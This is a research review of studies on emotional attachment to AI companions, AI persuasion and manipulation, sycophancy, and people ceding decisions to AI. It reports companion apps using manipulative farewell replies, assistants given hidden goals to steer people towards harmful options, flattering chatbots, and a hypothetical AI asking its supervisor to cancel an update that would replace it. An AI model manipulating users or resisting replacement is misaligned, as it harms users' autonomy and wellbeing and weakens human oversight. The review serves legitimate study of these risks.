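The novelty of the relationship-seeking AI wore off. In the first conversation, people found it 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding AI, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points, because they had grown slightly bored with the relationship-seeking AI and warmed to the other. They also felt less understood over the weeks. Yet their separation distress rose by about 2 points a week on average, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking AI.

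Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction research, which distinguishes liking something from wanting it. A smoker may enjoy cigarettes less each year and still crave them. They classified 23% of participants as showing early signs of such dependency because these participants came to like the AI less but felt more distress at being separated from it. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would fit this pattern.

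One reason to be cautious about that classification is that it depends only on whether each person's trend went up or down, so someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone in real distress. Also, most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose both their access and a paid activity. Losing the paid activity might make anyone a little sad. That could explain some of the rise seen with both the friendly and formal versions, but not the difference between them, because everyone was paid.

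To measure attachment without relying on questionnaires, the researchers told participants at the end of the month-long study that the servers would be shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the AI. 44% accepted, although it took extra time for no extra pay. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of people who had talked with the AI only once, which suggests that somewhat under 30% of the latter group did so. However, people were not randomly assigned to have one conversation or many. Among the month-long participants, relationship-seeking AI did not lead to more goodbyes on average than relationship-avoiding AI, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. About 16% of those who said goodbye felt worse about it afterwards.

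Relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood slightly after a conversation, but that benefit also faded. After four weeks, it had made no detectable difference to a combined measure of anxiety, depression and wellbeing (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations), and it had no significant effect on loneliness and social connection. The intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small differences between relationship-seeking and formal AI, but they don't show whether using either kind was better than using none.

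The researchers also assigned half the participants to personal and emotional topics and half to debates about British policy. Emotional topics raised reliance by 8.6 points, three times as much as the relationship-seeking manner did. The effect was this large partly because one of the two questions about reliance asked whether people wished they could talk to the AI about their problems or decisions. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. Letting the AI remember earlier conversations had surprisingly little effect.

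### Do people get hooked?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trial of ChatGPT run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Participants used the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, either by text, with an emotionally expressive voice, or with a more businesslike voice. The researchers asked some participants to discuss personal topics and others to discuss impersonal ones, and let the rest choose.

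Emotional dependence on the chatbot was low after a week, averaging 1.45 on a 1-to-5 scale of distress at being separated from it and feelings of needing it. People who used it for longer each day were more dependent, lonelier and less sociable by the end. But participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed it.

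Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, Fang and colleagues found less dependence with the expressive voice than with plain text. This comparison is hard to interpret because the voice made people use the chatbot for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore probably keener to use it than someone who talked for six minutes. The comparison in the exciting-film example has the same flaw.

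The trial's results on conversation topics also conflict with Kirk's. After adjusting for time in the same way, Fang and colleagues found slightly less dependence among people who discussed personal matters than among those who chose their own subjects. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) likewise question the common assumption that people seek emotional support from AI deliberately. For example, someone may ask for help with a spreadsheet and end up talking about the boss who requested it.

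Unlike the ChatGPT trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared using a chatbot with doing another activity. It randomly assigned 183 Americans to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, an app designed for companionship, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika users wanted company and support more than the word-game players did after one and two weeks, but not after three.

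Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had kept using Replika or playing the word games. Of those who replied, 40 of 65 (62%) had continued with the games after the trial and 14 of 65 (22%) had continued with Replika. By the time of the follow-up, 26 were still playing the games and six were still using Replika. If three weeks with a companion app often created a strong bond, more of these people would have wanted to keep their companion.

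However, researchers chose the companion for these participants. People who download Replika themselves may want a relationship from the start, and so be more likely to become attached. The trial offers some support for this. Participants who began with a stronger wish for company were more inclined to see the chatbot as human-like, and those who saw it that way reported a larger effect on their social lives. Loneliness did not predict seeing the chatbot as human-like, and psychologically vulnerable people did not report larger effects than others.

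Guingrich and Graziano also review earlier studies, which had mixed results. In a 2021 study, 118 people talked seven times with an older chatbot called Mitsuku and liked it less over time. In a 2025 study, people who had emotional conversations with modern chatbots for five weeks became more attached to them, but not more dependent on them. The newer chatbots are much better at conversation, which may explain some of the difference. The models in all these trials are now out of date, so even the recent results may understate what current systems can do.

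### When a companion changes or disappears

People may not know how attached they are to something until they lose it. Researchers can't ethically create a bond in order to break it, but companies have sometimes done something similar by changing their products.

In February 2023 the companion app Replika suddenly stopped its characters from taking part in erotic role play. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues found that many users felt their companion was no longer the same individual, and that those who felt this more strongly mourned more and valued the new version less. Later that year another companion app, Soulmate, shut down. The communication researcher Jaime Banks collected accounts from its users, some of whom grieved for their companion as if it had died.

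People can also react strongly to chatbots that were not built for companionship. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) examines people who treat a general-purpose chatbot as a companion. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Some said they had lost a friend, though others simply preferred how GPT-4o wrote.

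*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) reports a survey of 4,076 people who used ChatGPT's voice mode, including some of its heaviest users. The questions included whether a change in ChatGPT's voice or personality would upset them. Both heavy and ordinary users seemed sensitive to such changes, heavy users slightly more so. But the survey was an optional pop-up, and people who care about ChatGPT's personality may have been more likely to answer it.

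The same problem affects the accounts of lost companions. Users who didn't mind the loss had little reason to write about it, so these accounts show that some people grieve, but not how many. Anger at a company is also different from grief. Replika's users had lost a feature that some of them had paid for, and customers complain when a company withdraws a product they like.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists users' vulnerability to a product's withdrawal among the dangers of these systems. A human friend can also leave, but a company can remove thousands of companions at once.

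### A bond, or liking and habit?

De Freitas argued in 2026 that users' relationships with AI companions are attachments in the sense that psychologists use for relationships between people. He found evidence of all four usual signs of attachment among these users, according to *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, a summary by the HBS AI Institute at Harvard.

| Sign of attachment | What it could look like with an AI companion |
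|---|---|
| Keeping close | talking to it every night before bed |
| Distress at separation | grieving when the app closes |
| Safe haven | turning to it after an argument or bad news |
| Secure base | feeling confident enough to go to a party because it will be there afterwards |

The 14 Replika users in one study had made the app part of their daily routines, and some spent hours on it. In another study, Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant felt less close to it than to the people in their lives.

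De Freitas suggests that a companion app may suit the attachment system better than a person does, because it answers at once, rarely criticises and never has a bad day. He calls such companions "hyper attachment objects". They can also appeal to people's urge to care for others. A companion that claims to be lonely may make its user feel guilty about logging off, much as a swindler's story about being in hospital makes his victim want to rescue him. De Freitas distinguishes a secure bond with an AI, which can be a reliable source of support, from a dysfunctional one, which may develop if the companion becomes unpredictable after an update.

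Habit and enjoyment could explain much of the evidence without attachment. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may miss it for a few days when it has gone, as people miss a television series when it ends. Kirk's questions do not rule this out. A participant could agree that she had used information from the AI because it had given her a good recipe, and she might be comfortable telling it secrets because it isn't a person and won't gossip about her. Separation distress comes closest to what Bowlby meant by attachment, but the researchers measured it with a single question about the end of the week's conversations.

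Four weeks is also short, given that a romantic partner seems to take about two years to become a secure base. Chatbots might become one faster because they are available at all hours, but nobody has shown that they do. None of the trials tested whether frightened participants turned to the AI before anyone else, or whether its availability made them braver.

Researchers have also started to adapt attachment questionnaires to AI. *Is your chatbot your friend?*, an article in the magazine Cosmos, describes such work at Waseda University in Japan. These questionnaires can show that some people want more reassurance from a chatbot than others do, but a person can have an anxious style without having formed a bond with the chatbot. In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider anxiously attached people a vulnerable group. They also found that people's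 conversations with ChatGPT could reveal their attachment style even when they only wanted help with homework.

A better test of attachment would be whether people refuse a substitute, as a frightened toddler refuses any adult but her mother. A user who only enjoys friendly conversation should be satisfied with an equally friendly chatbot. The Replika users who rejected the altered version as an impostor seem more like the toddler, but the new version was also less obliging, which could explain why they rejected it. A fairer experiment would replace a companion with one that behaved just as warmly but that users were told was a different companion.

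Some long-term users are probably attached in the full sense, though most trial participants probably were not. Knowing that a companion is artificial probably doesn't prevent a bond. Some romance fraud victims stayed attached after learning of the fraud, though they had formed the bond while they still believed the man was real.

### How common are strong bonds?

Using AI for company is fairly common. In Kirk's survey at the start of the month-long study, 33% of participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Far more of them used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT than apps designed for companionship. Younger people and heavy users of AI were more likely to have tried it.

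Using an AI system, even daily, does not prove that a person is attached to it. The 33% includes people who asked ChatGPT once how to cope with a break-up. Kirk and colleagues also cite a report that as many as 70% of American teenagers have used AI companions, but that figure is weak evidence of how many would be upset to lose one.

Emotional use of ChatGPT seems to be concentrated in a small group. Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for signs such as affection or requests for support in the voice conversations of about 6,000 heavy users. Most of these users showed most of the signs rarely or never, but the top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed some of them in more than half of their conversations. In the survey, only a minority of either heavy or ordinary users regarded ChatGPT as a friend. OpenAI employees led this research on their own company's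 product, and the classifiers sometimes make mistakes, but the low average dependence in the MIT trial is consistent with these findings. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) also concludes that the risks of companion apps seem concentrated in heavy users, many of them vulnerable and isolated.

No survey has yet measured how many people have a bond that would meet De Freitas's four criteria. The 4% who use AI for company every day are probably a better starting point for an estimate than the 33%, though many of them may have only a pleasant habit. But ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025, so if only one in a thousand had formed a strong attachment, that would have been more than 400,000 people.

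## Does AI persuade through emotion and warmth?

A chatbot can change people's minds without forming a bond with them. In the largest experiments so far, people talked with an AI for about 15 minutes, usually about politics, and many changed their views. Most of the evidence suggests that the AI persuaded them mainly by giving them a lot of information, so research on liking and arousal may not be a good guide to its influence. Emotional tactics have had clearer effects when chatbots used them to keep people talking.

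### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a position on British policy. They then discussed it by text with a person or an AI arguing for that position, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

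The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies they thought they could argue best, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
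|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

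Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims, but their improvement of about one point was not statistically significant.

In the first experiment, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. In a later experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Because models don't follow word limits exactly, the researchers adjusted the length they requested each day. If the overall target was 51 words and the AI had averaged 61 halfway through the experiment, they would ask for 41 from then on.

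With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

### Why the amount of information seems to matter

When the AI had to write short messages, as a human would, it was no more persuasive than a well-prepared human. The limits cut the checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to 12. If its lead had come from charm or skill at arguing, it should have kept some of that lead in short messages.

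Participants rated the slower AI lower, with the largest drops, about 12 points each, in the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6 or 7 points. Participants also found the slower AI more human-like, but this evidently did not make up for it saying less.

The number of claims also accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI conversations. Once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for it, AI and human persuaders no longer differed significantly. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so the AI's advantage probably didn't come just from writing more.

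This evidence is still indirect, because the researchers did not vary the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. The limits also made participants wait longer for replies and feel less understood, which may explain some of the lost persuasiveness. And claims and persuasion can correlate strongly across 13 group averages even if claims have little to do with why one person changes their mind and another does not.

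False information can also persuade. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in attitude. People whose partners made a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

People may not be weighing the claims, since in the elaboration likelihood model the number of arguments can itself act as a cue. The follow-up is only weak evidence that people did more than respond to this cue. Opinions based on cues should fade quickly, and the AI's effect was still detectable about ten months later, but it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. Because both effects had mostly disappeared, comparing them reveals little about how people had formed their opinions.

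### Would an emotional strategy have done better?

The experiments on policy could not show whether AI persuades through emotion and warmth, because the researchers had told every AI persuader to rely on information. An AI told to use facts will be less persuasive when it has room for fewer of them. An AI without that instruction might have told a moving story in 50 words and been as persuasive as it would be in a longer message.

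The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or sympathetic listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. This is only weak evidence that such approaches work no better than facts, because the persuaders chose when to use them, and someone who was losing the argument may have switched from facts to stories.

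Hackenburg and colleagues had chosen the information strategy because it worked best in an earlier experiment with about 77,000 participants, published in *Science* in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned different strategies to AI models. Telling a model to provide information made it more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values, or to listen and draw out their experiences before arguing, made it less persuasive than the simple instruction did.

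Hause Lin and colleagues tested the same idea in experiments, reported in 2025, in which chatbots argued for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. When the researchers barred a chatbot from using facts and evidence, it became much less persuasive.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) cites two studies in which written messages from language models seemed less persuasive when they appealed to emotion than when they used logical reasoning. In the paper's own experiment, 320 people predicted things such as whether a student would pass a course, with an AI's prediction to help them. When the AI explained its prediction, the explanation ranged from neutral to extremely persuasive. People followed the AI more often when it gave explanations, whether it was right or wrong, but more persuasive explanations did not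 meaningfully change how accurate their decisions were.

Giving information is therefore probably the better strategy for arguing about policy. But people expect reasons in such arguments, and most participants had no personal tie to the AI and little at stake. A lonely user may respond quite differently when an AI companion asks for a favour.

### Raising money for charity

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants talked with either an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity.

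The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with a control conversation, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. More than four months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

Again, the researchers had told the AI to use information, this time concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. They also asked participants about seven things that might encourage giving. One was emotional activation, meaning how much the partner had stirred their feelings. The others were information about the problem, information about what a donation would do, help with planning to give, a build-up from small commitments to larger ones, the thought that they might regret not giving, and encouragement to see themselves as generous.

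Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven. The largest differences were for planning (15.0 points), building up commitments (12.6) and information about what a donation would do (10.3). Participants also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

These ratings show that an AI instructed to give facts can still move people emotionally. A fact such as how many children a few pence will feed may both inform people and move them. But the ratings do not show that emotion caused the donations, because people who have just been convinced may rate a partner highly on everything. To find out what emotion added, researchers would have to present the same facts with and without the emotional appeal.

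### Praise, greetings and emojis

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang came closer to that design in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026). They told 407 British adults about an imaginary city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts. They then asked an AI assistant about the project and decided again.

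The assistant always used the same arguments to suggest that the experts had exaggerated the risks. For half the participants, it also conveyed warmth by opening with a greeting that praised the question and using emojis throughout its answers. Separately, the researchers had it relate its explanations to some participants' jobs or hobbies. For a chef, it might compare flood sensors to kitchen thermometers.

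The plain version of the assistant was the most persuasive. When the assistant was only made warmer, people's confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less on a 100-point scale, and adding only personal references had much the same effect. With both, the assistant was about as persuasive as the plain version.

| | Effect of warmth alone | Effect of personal references alone |
|---|---|---|
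| How far confidence in the experts fell | 7.2 points less | 7.1 points less |
| Decision about the budget | no detectable difference | no detectable difference |

In every group, more than half of the people who first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who first rejected it later approved it. People moved towards the assistant's view whether or not the assistant was friendly.

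Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, or that emojis made the assistant seem less competent. Their trust data fit the second explanation. People who considered the assistant competent were more persuaded, while those who felt more emotionally comfortable relying on it were less persuaded, other things equal. But the researchers measured trust only after the decision, and warmth had no detectable effect on either kind of trust.

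The finding that warmth backfires is fairly fragile. Its p-value was .031, and each group had only about 100 people. The researchers calculated that the study was likely to detect an effect only if it was somewhat larger than the one they found, so the true effect may well be smaller. The effect of warmth alone was also no longer significant after they adjusted for the length and readability of the answers. However, warmth changed both, so the adjustment may have removed part of its real effect.

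The experiment is better evidence that adding a little friendliness has little effect. Even the neutral assistant scored above the middle of the scale for warmth, probably because language models are friendly by default. A cheerful "Great question!" is also very different from the warmth that might matter in a relationship, such as remembering that a user's father is ill and asking how the operation went.

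### Flattery and agreement

Praising a question is also different from telling someone they are right. Sycophancy is AI researchers' term for a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or approve of whatever they do. A man might tell a chatbot that he has stopped speaking to his sister because she forgot his birthday. A sycophantic chatbot would say he was right to protect his feelings, while a more candid one might ask whether she was having a hard month.

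In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants talked with an AI about a real conflict of their own. Those who got a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more, thought its answers were better and were more willing to use it again. The experiment measured only whether people said they would repair the relationship, so we don't know how many later tried. But flattery seems to have affected something participants cared about, which many persuasion experiments do not test.

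In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues found a similar pattern with political views. In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and made them more certain they were right. A chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbot more and considered it unbiased.

Rathje's group also tried to separate the effect of the chatbot's approval from that of the facts it gave. The one-sided facts made people more extreme and certain, while the approval made the conversation more enjoyable. Approval may therefore bring people back for more conversations, in which the selected facts change their minds. Nobody has yet followed people for long enough to see whether this happens.

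Developers may find it hard to make a chatbot warm without also making it flatter users. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained language models to be warmer and found that this could make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Kirk's relationship-seeking AI also tended to agree with users.

### Saying goodbye to a companion

Some companion apps use emotional appeals when a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps by having another AI play the user, chat briefly and say goodbye, 200 times with each app. Five of the apps used emotional manipulation in an average of 37% of their replies to the goodbye, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

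To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Jessie replied with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative messages. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Extra time | Further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
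| She wants to say one more thing | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| She grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| She complains that the user owes her an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| She is surprised that they are leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| She says she exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five messages kept people in the conversation longer. De Freitas and colleagues report that engagement rose up to 14-fold, and the average message counts give a slightly larger multiple. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone wrote back after an ordinary goodbye. The most effective message added about three and a half replies and less than a minute and a half to the conversation.

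That message offered information by telling people there was "one more thing", and their curiosity about it helped explain why they stayed. The most openly emotional message, in which Jessie begged the user not to go, had the weakest effect. Some people found it needy, and one told Jessie that she would now stop existing.

People who felt angrier after a manipulative reply also wrote more, though they did not stay longer, which suggests that they were telling Jessie off. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain the increase. Of the people who wrote back, about 75% repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite or otherwise softened their replies.

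The researchers randomly assigned the messages, so we can be confident that the messages caused people to stay. The role of anger and curiosity is less certain because participants rated these feelings only after the conversation ended. The comparison with an ordinary goodbye also exaggerates the effect of emotion, because a question or an unfinished remark invites a reply even if it stirs no feeling, while "Take care" closes the conversation. A neutral question, such as whether the user found the chat useful, would be a fairer comparison.

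In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it does not seem to depend on growing closeness. Messages that appeal to guilt might, because few people feel guilty about leaving someone they met 15 minutes earlier. None of the experiments included a long relationship.

Obvious manipulation can also drive customers away. When De Freitas and colleagues showed people the messages in an imaginary app, those who saw the companion grab the user or beg them to stay were more inclined to give up the app and warn others about it. The "one more thing" message did not have this effect, although people recognised it as manipulative. A company that wants to keep users talking therefore has good reason to arouse their curiosity rather than plead with them.

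### Telling an AI to manipulate

Two experiments tested whether psychological tactics help an AI mislead people. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary dilemmas about money or emotional problems. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones, such as paying for a product that did not exist or dealing with a conflict by blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI and rated them again.

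One group of participants had an honest assistant. A second group had an assistant with a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option. A third group had an assistant with the same hidden goal and a set of manipulation tactics from psychology, including charm, guilt and false urgency.

| Share of cases in which people switched to a harmful option | Money | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
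| Honest assistant | 28% or 36% | 13% |
| Hidden goal | 61% or 62% | 42% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 60% | 42% |

(Sabour and colleagues report two different figures for some of the decisions about money.)

The hidden goal made a large difference. Adding the tactics had no clear further effect, but it made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial decisions, 29% of people who faced the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only the hidden goal.

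With about 40 people in each combination of assistant and topic, the experiment could have missed a difference of ten percentage points, and the choices were hypothetical. The assistant without the list of tactics could also still have used charm or alarm. So the result shows that instructions to use psychological tactics added little, but not that the AI succeeded without using such tactics.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran a much larger test for Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Two groups discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of pushing them towards a particular view. For one group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. For the other, they did not tell it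 to use these tactics, and told it not to deceive people. A third group read cards with one-sided arguments instead.

The researchers measured beliefs and behaviour separately. To measure behaviour, they gave people the chance to act, such as by signing a petition or giving up part of their pay for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the petitions, charities and products, but participants did not learn this until afterwards.

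| Topic | Beliefs, compared with reading cards | Behaviour, compared with reading cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More people strengthened or reversed their view | More signed a petition, but no detectable difference in donations |
| Investment | More people strengthened or reversed their view | More staked their bonus on their chosen investments, but no detectable difference in requests to see an adviser |
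| Food supplements | More people reversed their view, but only with the manipulative instructions | No detectable difference |

An AI that changed people's beliefs did not always change what they did. Someone persuaded to support a policy may sign a petition because it is free, but not give £3. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite their own earlier research, in which AI's effects on attitudes and on political action could be unrelated, and conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act. Evidence that information changes opinions therefore does not show that it is the best way to get people to act.

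In the conversations about policy, 30% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 9% when it had only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions had much the same effect on people's beliefs and behaviour there. Elsewhere in the study, the instructions made the model more effective in a few cases, such as strengthening views about investments and reversing views about supplements.

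Akbulut and colleagues also examined which tactics correlated with successful persuasion. When the model appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to change their beliefs or act as its messages encouraged. When it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people's surroundings, such as the information they were getting, people were more likely to change their beliefs. Contempt and suspicion are also emotional, so these results don't simply show that reason persuades better than emotion.

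These correlations are exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for multiple comparisons. The model also chose when to use each tactic. It may have used fear and guilt mostly when someone was already resisting, in which case these appeals would correlate with failure even if they did no harm. Fear appeals from human communicators usually work, especially when they include a remedy, but nobody has yet randomly assigned an AI to make such appeals with and without a remedy.

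## Do people give up decisions or control to an AI that appeals to them?

Getting someone to change their mind about a flood barrier is much easier than getting them to hand over something that matters. People who worry about the second possibility often imagine an AI that wins a person's affection or pity and then gets control it should not have. Their argument has five premises:

1. Someone becomes attached to an AI system or feels sorry for it.
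2. That feeling changes how they judge what the system tells them or asks for.
3. It still does so when the decision is large and costly.
4. The person has the power to give the system control or to leave it running.
5. Nobody else prevents or reverses the decision.

Suppose Nadia supervises an AI system that schedules repairs for a water company, and she has come to enjoy talking to it. The system asks her to cancel an update that would replace it. She may install the update anyway, despite her fondness for the system. She may agree to talk for five more minutes but refuse to risk the town's water supply. She may not have the authority to cancel the update. If she does cancel it, her manager may notice and install it.

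The first three premises are about psychology, but the last two depend on how an organisation works, such as who has the passwords and how many people have to approve a change. Experiments on feelings can't establish those last two premises.

A chain of five premises can be weak even if each is plausible. If each had a 50% chance of holding given the ones before it, all five would hold only about 3% of the time. But if 100 people were in Nadia's position and decided independently, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one would give in. These figures are only illustrative, and real decisions would not be independent, because many supervisors would follow the same rules and use similar systems. Still, "most people would give in" and "somebody would give in" are very different claims.

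People might also hand over control to an AI they have no feelings for, because it is quicker than they are or usually right. For example, a shop owner might let software set her prices without being fond of it. So evidence that people rely on AI supports this argument only if their feelings explain the reliance.

### Advice, delegation and the off switch

People can yield to an AI in several ways. If Tom asks a chatbot whether to apply for a job and follows its advice, he has still made the decision himself. If he lets the chatbot choose the jobs and send applications that he doesn't check, he has delegated the decision. If he notices that it is applying for jobs he doesn't want and leaves it running, he has declined to switch it off.

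Tom has ceded control only when he delegates the decision or declines to stop the system. Someone who delegates a great deal can still be quick to cancel when something goes wrong, and someone who never takes a machine's advice might leave one running out of pity. How much control Tom cedes by leaving a system on also depends on what it can do, so he cedes none by leaving on a talking toy.

### Following personal advice

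*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people act on a chatbot's advice about their own lives. Most of the 2,302 British adults in the study spent 20 minutes talking with GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked with it about hobbies. The researchers told everyone that the advice came from an AI and should be treated with caution. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned and said whether they had followed the advice.

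Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies. The hobbies figure suggests that people readily say they followed a chatbot's suggestions on almost anything, which makes the figure for personal problems less striking. Nobody checked whether they had. The study had no human advisers, so we can't tell whether people would have followed a friend's advice more or less often.

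Participants were no less likely to follow advice when more was at stake. The researchers had a language model rate how consequential the advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how much time it would take. Participants said they had followed more than 60% of the advice with "high" or "very high" stakes. They were most likely to act when their problem was moderately serious, but 62% still did when it was very serious. This is the study's best evidence that influence might extend to larger decisions, but Luettgau and colleagues note that most participants raised fairly low-stakes issues, so even the advice rated highest may have been much less consequential than selling a house or leaving a marriage.

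The advice was also nearly all sensible. A filter caught potentially harmful replies and the model wrote new ones, though even without the filter, fewer than 1% of participants would have seen such a reply. Following sensible advice is not a failure of judgement, and the study could not test whether people would have followed bad advice as readily.

There was little sign that feelings explained why people followed the AI. Giving participants' personal details to GPT-4o raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, but the advice may simply have been more useful because it took their circumstances into account. An overall measure of how much the chatbot flattered and agreed with people did not predict whether they followed its advice. In an unplanned analysis of the measure's parts, flattery and validation-seeking were each linked to following the advice more, but people who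 invite flattery may differ in other ways. In the flood-barrier experiment, people also sided with the assistant against the experts whether or not it was friendly.

Following the advice did not seem to leave people better off. Those who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than a control group who chatted about hobbies, and after two to three weeks there was no detectable difference between the groups.

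*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) measured what people did with an AI's advice instead of asking them. In the experiment, 400 people chose a pension portfolio, received the AI's recommendation and chose again. Labelling the recommendation as GPT-4o's did not measurably change how closely people followed it, and neither did adding GPT's reasons. For each extra unit of distance between someone's first choice and the recommendation, their final choice was 0.93 units further from the recommendation, which is what we would expect if most people hardly changed their choice.

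The two studies differ in too many ways for us to say why their results look so different. People may find it easier to take a suggestion about sleep or a difficult colleague than to change an investment they have just chosen. They may also say they follow advice more often than researchers would find by measuring their behaviour.

### Handing over judgement in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that people were giving up their own judgement. Claude.ai is the consumer website for Anthropic's chatbot, and Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so this was partly a company's study of its own product.

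The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are wrong, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into putting economic needs above a forest she cares about. Or she might keep her beliefs and values but let the AI write a public comment that does not express them.

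On this definition, relying on a tool or an expert is not necessarily a loss. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she uses GPS still gets where she wants to go. A patient who defers to a good doctor may be doing what she thinks best.

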